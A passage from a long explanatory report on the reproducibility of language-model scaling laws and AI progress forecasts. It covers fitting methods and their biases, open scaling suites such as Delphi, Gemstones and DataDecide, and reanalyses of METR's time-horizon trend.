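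A large ratio of compute can also correspond to a small difference in loss. With Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, a 14-fold increase in compute up to 9 × 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by only about 0.09, and a 146-fold increase up to the same point lowers it by about 0.21. An error of 0.09 might be acceptable to someone predicting the loss of a planned model, but it would make an estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss wrong by a factor of 14.

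### How a search can certify a fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei's slower method can guarantee that a fit is close to the best possible. It is a form of branch and bound that works on boxes, which are sets of ranges with one range per coefficient.

1. Rewrite the formula so that raising any coefficient can only raise the predicted losses. The lowest corner of a box then gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest corner gives the highest.
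2. Compare each observed loss with the predictions that the box allows. Run 2 in the invented table had a loss of 3.07. If a box allows only predictions from 3.10 to 3.30, every fit in it misses that run by at least 1 per cent, which costs a penalty of at least 0.000009.
3. Average these unavoidable penalties over all the runs. No fit in the box can have a lower fitting loss than this average.
4. Discard the box if its average is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, cut the box in half and repeat the steps for each half.
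5. Stop when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest average among the remaining boxes.

The guarantee applies only to the ranges in the starting box and to the chosen formula and penalty. The computation also grows quickly with the number of coefficients. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of steps by about 8 for three coefficients and about 32 for five, though in practice the search discards most boxes early.

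For five coefficients, the method can certify that a single fit is close to the best, but certifying the full range of predictions from near-best fits is much harder. The standard fits on the four real datasets are already within 0.00001 of the minimum fitting loss, and certifying a range at that tolerance would have taken more computation than Mlodozeniec and Frei had available. The 14-fold to 146-fold gaps therefore have no guarantee, unlike the synthetic range, which took under a minute to certify for each end at each budget.

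### Why IsoFLOP fits are biased

The IsoFLOP method avoids the five-coefficient search, so it is easier to repeat exactly, but analysts who use it can all get the same wrong answer.

The problem is the shape of the curve. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size for its budget. Near the best size, the Chinchilla formula gives

$$L \approx L_{min} + K\left(w^2 + \frac{\beta-\alpha}{3}\,w^3\right)$$

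where K is a positive constant. A parabola can match the w² term but not the w³ term, which raises one side of the curve and lowers the other. The best-fitting parabola moves sideways to compensate, and its minimum moves with it. When α equals β, the w³ term vanishes and the minimum stays put.

For evenly spaced models from 1/k to k times the best size, this approximation puts the shift at roughly

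$$\Delta w \approx \frac{(\alpha-\beta)(\ln k)^2}{10}$$

With α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and k = 16, the shift is 0.046. The fitted model is about 5 per cent too large and its token count about 5 per cent too small, which roughly matches Czech and colleagues' simulations. Because the shift is the same at every budget, the fitted exponents are correct, but every recommended size is wrong by the same factor. When Czech and colleagues simulated exponents that differ threefold, the error in the token count reached 23 per cent.

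Narrowing the range of sizes reduces this bias but makes another one worse. Researchers have to guess the best size before training, and if the guess is off, most of the points lie on one side of the minimum. A narrow range then contains too little of the curve to correct the mistake. If the guess also gets worse as the budget grows, the exponents are wrong too. In simulations that combined these problems with very unequal exponents, the error in the token count reached almost 35 per cent.

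Czech and colleagues extrapolated the digitised Llama 3 runs to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model. The optimal token count from the IsoFLOP fit was about 60 per cent higher than that from the parametric fit. If the parametric fit is right, following the IsoFLOP fit would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute, because a budget 6.5 per cent smaller could reach the same loss if divided optimally between model size and training tokens. They estimate the waste at $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

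Unequal exponents explain almost none of this cost, because α and β are nearly equal in the Llama 3 fit. In a simulation with the same exponents, a narrow range of sizes and a drifting guess, the waste was only 0.2 per cent, or about 39,000 dollars. The choice of data was again decisive, since most of the 6.5 per cent disappeared when Czech and colleagues dropped points far from the centre of each curve and budgets where the curve was nearly flat.

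The IsoFLOP method is also less precise than the parametric fit on the same runs. In simulations with equal exponents and perfectly centred sizes, where it has no bias, its estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance. Czech and colleagues favour their own method, which searches only over α and β and solves for the other three coefficients by linear regression. It was slightly more reliable than the standard parametric fit in their simulations. But it relies on squared errors in the loss itself and, as Mlodozeniec and Frei point out, can't be applied directly to the usual Huber loss on logarithms.

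### Runs that can't separate size from data

Sometimes the trouble starts before anyone fits a curve. Consider two invented laws, both with α = β = 0.35 and the same E. One has A = 400 and B = 1,000, and the other has A = 600 and B = 429. For any model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they predict the same loss, because

$$400 + \frac{1000}{20^{0.35}} \approx 600 + \frac{429}{20^{0.35}} \approx 750$$

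A study that trained every model at that ratio of tokens to parameters couldn't distinguish the two laws, however many models it trained. Changing the optimiser or penalty used in the fit wouldn't help, because the runs don't contain the necessary information. Yet the best ratio is about 14 tokens per parameter under the law with A = 400 and 0.4 under the other.

In practice α and β usually differ a little, so separating A from B is possible but difficult. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, from May 2026, proves that when all runs share the same tokens-per-parameter ratio, a standard measure of how poorly the data separate A from B grows as 1/(α − β)². Halving the gap between the exponents therefore roughly quadruples this measure.

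The paper's experiments compared two sets of small models. The narrow set had 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The wide set paired each of 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of data, which gave ratios from below 1 to over 50. The fit to the narrow set explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in loss among its own runs, compared with 95.3 per cent for the wide set. On runs held back from both sets, the narrow set's fit explained 83.7 per cent and the wide set's explained 93.2 per cent.

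The wide set won 97.3 per cent of 1,500 comparisons on the held-back runs, but these comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same trained models with different random seeds for the optimiser. It is fairer to count each combination of text, formula and number of passes through the data once. The wide set had the lower average error in 49 of these 50 combinations.

The result is less clear outside these small models. The same paper compared wide and narrow subsets of equal size from ten public releases, and the wide subsets did better only 50 per cent of the time. On the five releases in which every run had finished training, the figure was 47 per cent. It was 53 to 76 per cent when only the wide subset passed the paper's test for adequate coverage. The mathematical argument is sound, but other errors may well matter as much at larger scales.

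On Wikipedia text, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.36 in the narrow fit and C^0.68 in the wide one. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be 12 times as large under the narrow fit and 110 times as large under the wide one. The wide fit put the irreducible loss E at zero, the lowest value allowed. Real text is not perfectly predictable, so that estimate must be wrong, and the wide fit isn't clearly more reliable than the narrow one.

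An outsider can check coverage from a list of model sizes and token counts, without the loss values. Of the 24 published designs that the paper tested, 11 passed, including Chinchilla's, and 13 failed, mostly by a modest margin. A team can also run the check before training. For example, a design with 20 runs split evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter would pass.

### Coefficients, ratios and losses

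"Do the results agree?" can mean three things, and the answer differs for each.

The coefficients A and B often can't be recovered from the data. Czech and colleagues found that even with noise-free data, changing A or B slightly near the best fit hardly changed the total error, which was hundreds of billions of times more sensitive to changes in the exponents. Two papers can therefore report very different values of A even when their measured losses agree. Comparing the fitted curves is more informative than comparing the coefficients one by one.

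The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters is usually more stable than the coefficients, because some of their errors cancel. In the table that opens this section, β varies by 12 per cent but the exponent for N by only 2 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found a ratio near 20 under three ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters. Changing the rows of data affects the ratio more, as the drop from 18 to between 6 and 8 shows.

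Errors in the ratio, like the faulty Chinchilla coefficients, matter fairly little to a team training a model but much more for forecasts of data demand.

The extrapolated loss can be stable over moderate distances. The three fits in the opening table predict a loss between 1.98 and 2.02 for the Chinchilla model itself, although its budget is nearly 600 times the largest in the fit. Further out, the prediction depends more and more on E, the loss floor, which no run measures directly. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss are much less certain. The curve is so flat near the floor that a small change in E greatly changes the compute required, which is why the estimates for a loss of 1.95 differ by a factor of 36.

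The stability of the ratio is thus poor evidence for the stability of a forecast.

### What analysis code adds to a run table

An outsider who has only the run table and gets different coefficients can't easily tell whether the original team made a mistake or a different reasonable choice. Analysis code settles this because it records the filter that removed rows, the starting points, the penalty and the optimiser's stopping rule.

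With the code, an outsider can also test how much each choice matters by restoring the dropped runs, changing the penalty or removing the largest models, and see the new forecast within minutes. Authors could do the same and publish the range of results alongside their preferred fit. This would need no new training, and the range would be more useful to a forecaster than a bootstrap interval, which holds all of these choices fixed.

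Analysis code can't show that the analyst's choices were right, and neither the code nor the run table can supply measurements that weren't made. One common omission is how much the loss varies with the random seed. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that each loss in their four datasets comes from a single training run, so nobody can estimate this variation from those datasets.

The released data and code aren't enough to test whether the formula holds beyond the largest run. Someone has to train a bigger model and compare its loss with a prediction made beforehand, as the Delphi project did with seven larger runs that it left out of its fit.

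## Which scaling studies have released everything, and who has used the releases?

A few teams have released nearly everything from a scaling study, and other researchers have since used their runs to produce new findings. The largest of these runs used about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/380 of what Meta used to train its biggest Llama 3 model.

An early example is *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* (Cherti et al., 2023), which studied models that match images with captions. Cherti and colleagues trained the models on public collections of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs and released their code, models and test results. OpenAI had published similar models but kept the training data private. As scale increased, OpenAI's models improved faster at classifying images, while the open models improved faster at retrieving them. Cherti and colleagues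 attributed this difference to the training data, but they could not inspect OpenAI's.

In 2024, Gadre and colleagues built a comparable testbed of 104 language models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three text collections. From small runs, they predicted the losses of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion, each of which took 300 times as much compute. They also published scores on 46 tests, which researchers later used in a dispute about whether such scores can be predicted.

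### Suites built for reuse

In most scaling studies, the big models have roughly the same proportions as the small ones, so the runs can't show whether a deep, narrow model beats a shallow, wide one. For *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues varied the shape, training 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with 11 different widths and between 3 and 80 layers. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens of Dolma, a public corpus, and saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens. Including extra runs to test the learning rate and its schedule, the suite has over 4,000 checkpoints and used more than 10 trillion training tokens.

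McLeish and colleagues released the checkpoints, the logged metrics and the fitting code. A cache of the fitting data is on Hugging Face, with a warning that it is very large and a suggestion to download only the files needed. The logs include the time each training step took, so they could compare models by GPU hours as well as by FLOP. Deep models reached a lower loss for the same FLOP but took much longer to train with common open-source software.

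In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can be used to predict which training corpus will produce the best large model. They crossed 25 corpora with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models and over 30,000 checkpoints. They released the models and checkpoints, and also the corpora, which few teams release. Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models picked the better of two corpora about 80 per cent of the time, and none of the eight scaling-law methods they tried was more accurate for the same compute.

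DataDecide is very good for choosing a corpus, but it has two limits. Only the 1-billion-parameter models have three complete seeds, because the team stopped the second and third seeds of the smaller models early. Every model also trains towards 100 tokens per parameter, so the finished runs can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data, which makes the suite nearly useless for refitting Chinchilla's formula.

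Will Held and colleagues released another 255 models in 2025, along with their code. They trained the models at fixed compute budgets to measure whether scale narrows performance gaps, for example between academic subjects or regional varieties of English. Held then led Delphi, the largest of the open suites.

### Delphi and its registered forecast

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, released Delphi in May 2026. Its starting point is a recipe that turns a compute budget into a complete training configuration. Kaplan's fixed warmup had been too long for small models, whereas in Delphi warmup always takes the first 10 per cent of a run, and the learning rate always winds down over the last 20 per cent. Longer runs also get a lower learning rate, through a correction factor of

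$$\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^{0.3}, \qquad T_0 = 2.5 \text{ billion tokens}$$

where T is the number of training tokens. The factor is 0.74 for a run of 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for one of 628 billion. The optimiser holds the overall size of most weight matrices constant, which makes weight decay, a setting that other teams have to tune, unnecessary.

The team used this recipe to train 81 small models at fixed budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Model sizes vary widely at each budget. One model at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. The team fitted a scaling law to the small runs and used it to predict seven larger ones: three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³.

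The team registered its forecast for the largest run in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, this model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, and its final loss came within 0.2 per cent of the prediction. For a loss between 2 and 3, that is an error of at most 0.006, not much more than twice the noise between Chinchilla's repeated runs, so the forecast was about as accurate as one could reasonably hope.

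Mlodozeniec and Frei found that curves fitting these same 81 runs almost equally well give widely different predictions at 300 times the compute. Registering the prediction in advance matters here because an analyst who already knew the result could have picked a fit that matched it.

Marin describes the forecast as "using 300× less compute than the training run itself". That is true of the largest small run alone, but can't be true of all 81 together. Fitting a parabola takes at least three runs, and three runs at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP use 1/110 of the large run's compute, so the real saving was probably well below 110-fold. The 300-fold figure is a fair measure of how far the curve was extrapolated beyond its data.

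The release covers almost every item that an outsider could want:

- checkpoints for the small runs and the seven large ones, including copies saved partway through training
- the data behind every figure in the project's write-up, with a link on each row to the log of the original run
- the code for the recipe
- programs that rebuild the exact training mixture from three public collections

Some older releases have been damaged because the data they relied on was taken down. McLeish and colleagues note that two earlier model collections used the Pile, a corpus that has since gone offline over copyright. LAION, the group behind the image collections that Cherti and colleagues used, also withdrew its data in 2023 after researchers found links to child abuse images. It published a cleaned version the next year. Delphi's programs get around this problem by not redistributing the text, but they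 will work only as long as the three sources stay online.

### What outsiders found in Delphi's logs

Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, used the logs to test another forecasting method. They gave the 81 small runs to TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting missing values in tables, and had it predict the final losses of the seven large runs. Its mean error was 0.0093, about half the 0.0182 for Delphi's law. On the 10²³ FLOP run, the longest extrapolation, TabPFN's error was 0.032, and Delphi's law did much better. An ordinary Chinchilla fit was far worse than either, with an error of 0.149.

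By these numbers, if both teams measured loss in the same way, Delphi's average error on the large runs was at least three times its 0.2 per cent error on the largest one. The law is still impressive, but the headline result seems to have involved some luck. Nobody can say how much, because there was only one run at 10²³ FLOP.

Li and Liu also used losses from partway through training. Giving TabPFN the first 20 per cent of a large run cut its average error on the rest by 56 per cent, but the forecast improved on only four of the seven runs.

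Marin has also publicly forecast the loss of a second run, besides Delphi. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) describes a registered forecast of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. According to the headline, the run's loss was lower than forecast. That is good for the model, but the difference is still a forecasting error, and its size matters more than its direction.

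Li and Liu then made a forecast for a still larger Marin model, with 535 billion parameters. On 25 August 2026, with 3.84 per cent of the training done, they froze a prediction for the rest. Over the next 14 measurements, which ran to 14.61 per cent of training, their average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's official scaling law. The comparison favours their forecast, because Marin's law used only four smaller runs and theirs also used the start of the large one. Without data from that start, TabPFN's error was 0.0788, worse than that of Marin's law. Li and Liu also acknowledge that they settled the scoring rules after the first two results had arrived.

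One study uses 11,091 training runs from six public collections, but its own code and saved predictions are due to be released only after a conference or journal accepts the paper.

### Pooled collections

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas gathered other teams' results on 485 published models instead of training new ones. They used the collection to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws and see which fitting practices gave the best predictions.

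Open Athena's *IsoFLOP Scaling Law Experiments* is a smaller pool with a stricter format. It puts 814 points from fixed-compute experiments into one table, each with a model size, token count, compute budget and loss, and it records how each set of points reached the table:

| Source of the points | Points | How Open Athena got them |
|---|---|---|
| Three Marin experiments | 258 | Exported training logs |
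| Li and colleagues' survey paper | 176 | Interpolated between logged checkpoints |
| Llama 3 | 133 | Digitised from a figure |
| Chinchilla, from Epoch | 123 | Digitised from a figure |
| Chinchilla, from an Apple repository | 124 | Copied from a file of unstated origin |

At least 256 of the points, or 31 per cent, are digitised. The Apple file probably comes from the same Chinchilla figure, which would raise the share to 47 per cent. Only the Marin rows, about a third of the total, come directly from the logs of the team that trained the models.

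Open Athena describes the collection as six experiments but lists seven, because Chinchilla appears twice, so an average over all seven counts Chinchilla double. The losses come from different texts and aren't comparable between experiments. The names of the Marin runs understate compute by a factor of three because they include only the forward pass, in which a model makes its predictions. Open Athena multiplied those budgets by three to match the usual 6ND.

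### Findings that needed someone else's runs

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) analysed the scores that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tests, without training any models of their own. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the tests (39 per cent). On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale or showed no clear trend.

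Krajewski and colleagues at Apple replied later the same year with new training runs. They found that, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a simple power law in compute described the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular tests. It also extrapolated better than the usual two-step method, which predicts loss and then converts it into accuracy. They published their losses and test scores, and Mlodozeniec and Frei refitted 149 runs from this release. Those runs cover five token-to-parameter ratios, from 10 to 160.

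The two results are compatible. A power law can work well on tests where small models already score above chance, and fail on harder ones because small models' scores show no trend to extend. The Delphi team had this problem below about 10²¹ FLOP. It fitted its law to the probability a model assigns to the right answer, then converted that probability into accuracy using a curve fitted to other public models.

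van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, used Delphi's checkpoints to try another way round it. Their test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which most Delphi models score close to zero. They made the problems easier by degrees, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by mixing a stronger model's predictions into its own. Then they fitted one formula to all the scores at once:

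$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; l + (a-l)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

C is compute and H is the amount of help. F is the score from guessing, l and a are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. In the formula, help can substitute for compute at a rate set by β₁ and β₂. A small model's score with a lot of help is therefore evidence about a large model's score with none. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

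The formula predicted the largest Delphi model's score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 percentage points when fitted only to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. A standard fit to the same models was off by 13 points, and including models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12.

Van Adrichem and colleagues could not have done this experiment from a run table alone, because they had to run the models on new prompts. The experiment was not a registered forecast, since the score could already be measured. The 3-point result comes from the version of the method that mixes in a stronger model. Percy Liang worked on both the paper and Marin, so this was not a fully outside use of the data.

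Researchers disagree about whether to include losses from partway through training when fitting scaling laws. Choshen and colleagues found that including them substantially improved predictions, and could test this across many model families only because other teams had published intermediate results. They also found that losses vary enough between seeds that training several small models can be more useful than training one large one. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, cites this finding, and it trains every model five times and averages the predictions.

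Li and colleagues, on the other hand, found that adding intermediate losses had unpredictable effects. Choshen and colleagues scored predictions of a larger model's loss, while Li and colleagues looked at the recommended split of compute, which is more sensitive to small distortions in the short runs. Using intermediate losses is therefore probably safe for steadying a loss forecast but riskier for choosing a model size. In either case, Choshen and colleagues advise leaving out the earliest part of training.

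McLeish and colleagues used Epoch's digitised Chinchilla data to show how much a scaling fit depends on which models a team trains. They picked five of their own models that had close counterparts in Chinchilla, matched the token counts, and refitted both sets. Chinchilla's exponent for model size (N) rose from 0.51 to 0.61, while their own fell from 0.70 to 0.63. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the full Chinchilla data imply a best model 35 times as large, and the reduced data imply one 69 times as large. They needed the Chinchilla data to show that the problem also affects a study with models of conventional shape.

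*Skaling* (2026) uses Farseer's runs to test the scaling formula itself. It fits several formulas to the runs that used less compute and predicts the 112 that used the most. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60 per cent and the Chinchilla formula's was 3.9 times as large, although a new formula usually does well in the paper that proposes it. The Chinchilla formula did worst near the best split of compute between model size and data, where practitioners most need it to be accurate. Its error there was 3.47 per cent.

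Reuse can also reveal gaps in a release. When Li and Liu predicted test scores for DataDecide's larger models, they found that the published scores for the 750-million-parameter models stop at 41 per cent of the planned training, although the losses continue further. They had to predict the last available score instead of the one at the end of training.

### What the suites cost, and how far they are from the frontier

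The teams mostly report compute rather than dollar costs, but Czech and colleagues' rate of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar allows a rough conversion. At that rate, DataDecide's 75 complete runs at 1 billion parameters, which took about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, would have cost about $25,000. The 22 Gemstones models would have cost around $20,000, if they are spread fairly evenly over their five size groups.

For Delphi, the seven large runs cost about $74,000 at this rate and the 81 small ones at most $14,000. More than half of the total went on the single run that tested the forecast. These figures exclude a separate sweep of 3,737 runs that the team used to tune the optimiser. That sweep is also public, and Li and Liu used it to predict the best settings for conditions they had held out. The settings they chose gave a loss only 0.0038 above the best the Delphi team had measured.

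Reusing runs takes almost no compute compared with training them. In one of Li and Liu's tests, TabPFN predicted 1,905 final losses in under two seconds on a single chip.

The last column below compares each suite's largest run with the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

| Suite | Models | Largest run (FLOP) | Main materials released | Llama 3's run is larger by |
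|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 104 | 8 × 10²¹ | Models, code, test scores | 5,000 times |
| Gemstones | 22, in over 4,000 checkpoints | 4 × 10²¹ | Checkpoints, logs, fitting code | 9,000 times |
| DataDecide | 1,050 | 6 × 10²⁰ | Checkpoints, corpora, test scores | 60,000 times |
| Held and colleagues (2025) | 255 | 1 to 3 × 10²⁰ | Models, code | Over 100,000 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 149 reused runs | About 3.5 × 10²² | Losses, test scores | 1,100 times |
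| Delphi | 88 | 10²³ | Checkpoints, logs, recipe code, data programs | 380 times |

Extrapolating from Delphi's largest run by the same factor as Delphi did would reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than that 2024 model used. Forecasts for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more therefore have to extrapolate further than any registered test of an open scaling law has so far, or rely on company runs that outsiders can't see.

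## Do forecasts of AI progress come with their code and data?

The best-known forecasts of AI progress are generally more open than the best-known scaling laws. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the results and analysis code behind its widely quoted trend, and outsiders have refitted it several times. The gaps are mostly in the forecasts' inputs, namely test questions that have to stay secret, training details that companies don't disclose, and opinions that can't be reproduced by running code.

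### From training runs to a date

Scaling laws predict loss, whereas forecasts usually concern what AI will be able to do and when. Getting from one to the other takes up to five steps:

1. An analyst fits coefficients to a set of training runs.
2. The coefficients turn a compute budget into a loss, a model size and a demand for data.
3. A second curve turns the loss, or the compute, into a test score or some other measure of ability.
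4. A projection of future budgets and training methods attaches a date.
5. Someone decides what score would amount to the ability in question, such as doing a researcher's job.

An error can enter at any step, and each later step makes it harder to spot. A forecaster who copies Chinchilla's β from the printed formula gets 0.28 with no uncertainty interval, so the uncertainty from step 1 is lost by step 2.

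Many forecasts avoid using Chinchilla's coefficients. METR extrapolates ability directly against release date, and other researchers start from the test scores of existing models. Forecasters using either method still have to attach a date and choose a threshold.

### When will the text run out?

Projections of when AI companies will run out of text depend on steps 1, 2 and 4. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, given Chinchilla's scaling laws and the trend towards larger models. Nostalgebraist made a similar argument in the post that Besiroglu and colleagues flagged for using the faulty fit.

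To illustrate the effect of the correction, suppose there are 100 trillion usable tokens and the largest training budget quadruples every year. The table shows the budget at which the best split of compute would need all of those tokens.

| Assumption | Budget that needs all the text (FLOP) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Original coefficients, as printed | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | – |
| Original coefficients, fuller values | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 4 months |
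| Refit | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 21 months |
| Refit, with every token used four times | 7.0 × 10²⁸ | 46 months |

The correction postpones the shortage by almost two years. With Epoch's interval of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, the delay would be between 13 and 33 months. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes through the same text are nearly as good as new text, and assuming such reuse adds another two years, more than the correction does.

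The refit also supports a weaker form of the idea that large models are short of data. Chinchilla's data penalty was twice its size penalty (0.16 against 0.08) under the printed coefficients, but the two are about equal under the refit.

Not every projection that cites Chinchilla used the faulty numbers. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, say that a model with 530 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens under Chinchilla's laws. The faulty coefficients would have given between 50 and 90 trillion, depending on the rounding, and the refit gives about 9 trillion. The 11 trillion must therefore come from one of Chinchilla's other two approaches, and the correction hardly affects it. Readers can't tell which approach a forecaster used from a citation alone, but they could from a few lines of released code.

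### METR's time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

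METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the analysis code and raw results, and logs corrections. Only 34 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 are public, and METR asks developers not to train on those. A model that has seen the answers can pass by recall, which would make the test invalid, so METR has a better reason for withholding tasks than most companies have for withholding a run table.

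Version 1.1, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the tasks had changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. Even so, *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the update, cited the faster rate as a sign that artificial general intelligence could be about three years away. METR released the data for both versions, so readers can check how much of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks.

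The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that a program can't score. In one of these, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An outsider could count such judgments from a file of scores, but would need to see the evaluation's design to dispute one.

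### Refitting the time horizons

One of the earliest reanalyses was *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a blog post by someone who had written a task for METR. The post reproduced the headline trend, then repeated the analysis using only fully private tasks, which moved the projected date for AI that can do month-long tasks to mid-2039.

METR's researchers replied that the filter had removed every task shorter than a minute. Early models fail all the longer tasks, so the trend now covered about two years of releases instead of six, and one of the researchers estimated that the error bars had become 6.9 times as wide. The short tasks were private too, so there was no reason to drop them. Restoring them moved the date back to mid-2030, only half a year later than with all the tasks. The blogger corrected the post. Both sides had the same data and agreed on what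 had gone wrong. The Epoch team could not reach such agreement about Chinchilla until one of that paper's authors explained the error.

In March 2026, METR found that its fitting program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. This raised the estimated horizon for the strongest models, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (METR, 2026) reports that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The code had been public for nearly a year by then, but the note doesn't say who first noticed the mistake.

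The same note tests other choices on Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, with a horizon of about 12 hours:

- Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent.
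- Pretending that the model had passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon to 9 hours, although this would have made it a strictly better model. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and push its midpoint out.

The last result is a strong reason not to take individual horizons too literally, and the small sample size is another. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post from December 2025, used the public task list to show that only 14 tasks took humans between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving.

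Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures they tried, but the gain came mostly from GPT-4-era models, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but warn that difficulty could level off again for longer tasks.

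*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how sensitive METR's results are to the human task times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting humans' failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, and the blogger asked METR for the data to test this. AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis, so the labour involved is becoming a weak reason not to check a public dataset.

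Together, the reanalyses support the trend much more strongly than any particular estimate of the horizon. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) also warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

For a forecast, though, the choice of trend matters more than most of these corrections. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in version 1.1, so reaching 167 hours, a month of full-time work, would take about five more doublings. Those doublings would take 32 months at the rate since 2019, 21 months at the rate since 2023, and 15 months at the rate since 2024. A 2.3-fold error in the horizon would shift the 21-month estimate by only five months. All three rates come from the same public results, and releasing more results can't show which rate will continue.

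### Forecasts from published scores

Training a family of models is expensive, but thousands of finished models already have public test scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built scaling laws from these instead. They assumed that a few underlying capabilities S explain a model's scores, and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability:

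$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(\text{score}) \approx w \cdot S + b$$

Each model family f, such as Llama 2, has its own coefficients θ and ν, while w and b are the same for every family. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 1. Across 77 models and eight tests, three capabilities explained about 97 per cent of the variation in scores, and the first alone explained nearly 80 per cent. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the method accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions.

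The inputs are unusually easy to check. Most of the scores come from public leaderboards, anyone can retest the open models, and the paper lists the compute estimate for each model. The method can also place a closed model like GPT-4 on the capability scale without knowing its compute. Forecasting from a future compute budget is harder, because the first equation requires compute figures that many companies don't publish.

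Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score one can expect from a given training budget by fitting a curve below which 98 per cent of models fall. The main leaderboard they relied on closed in March 2025, so they tested another 2,400 open models themselves and released the results as Proteus-2k. An outsider had already rerun *Prescriptive Scaling of LM Capabilities*, apparently the same analysis, and matched its six headline estimates.

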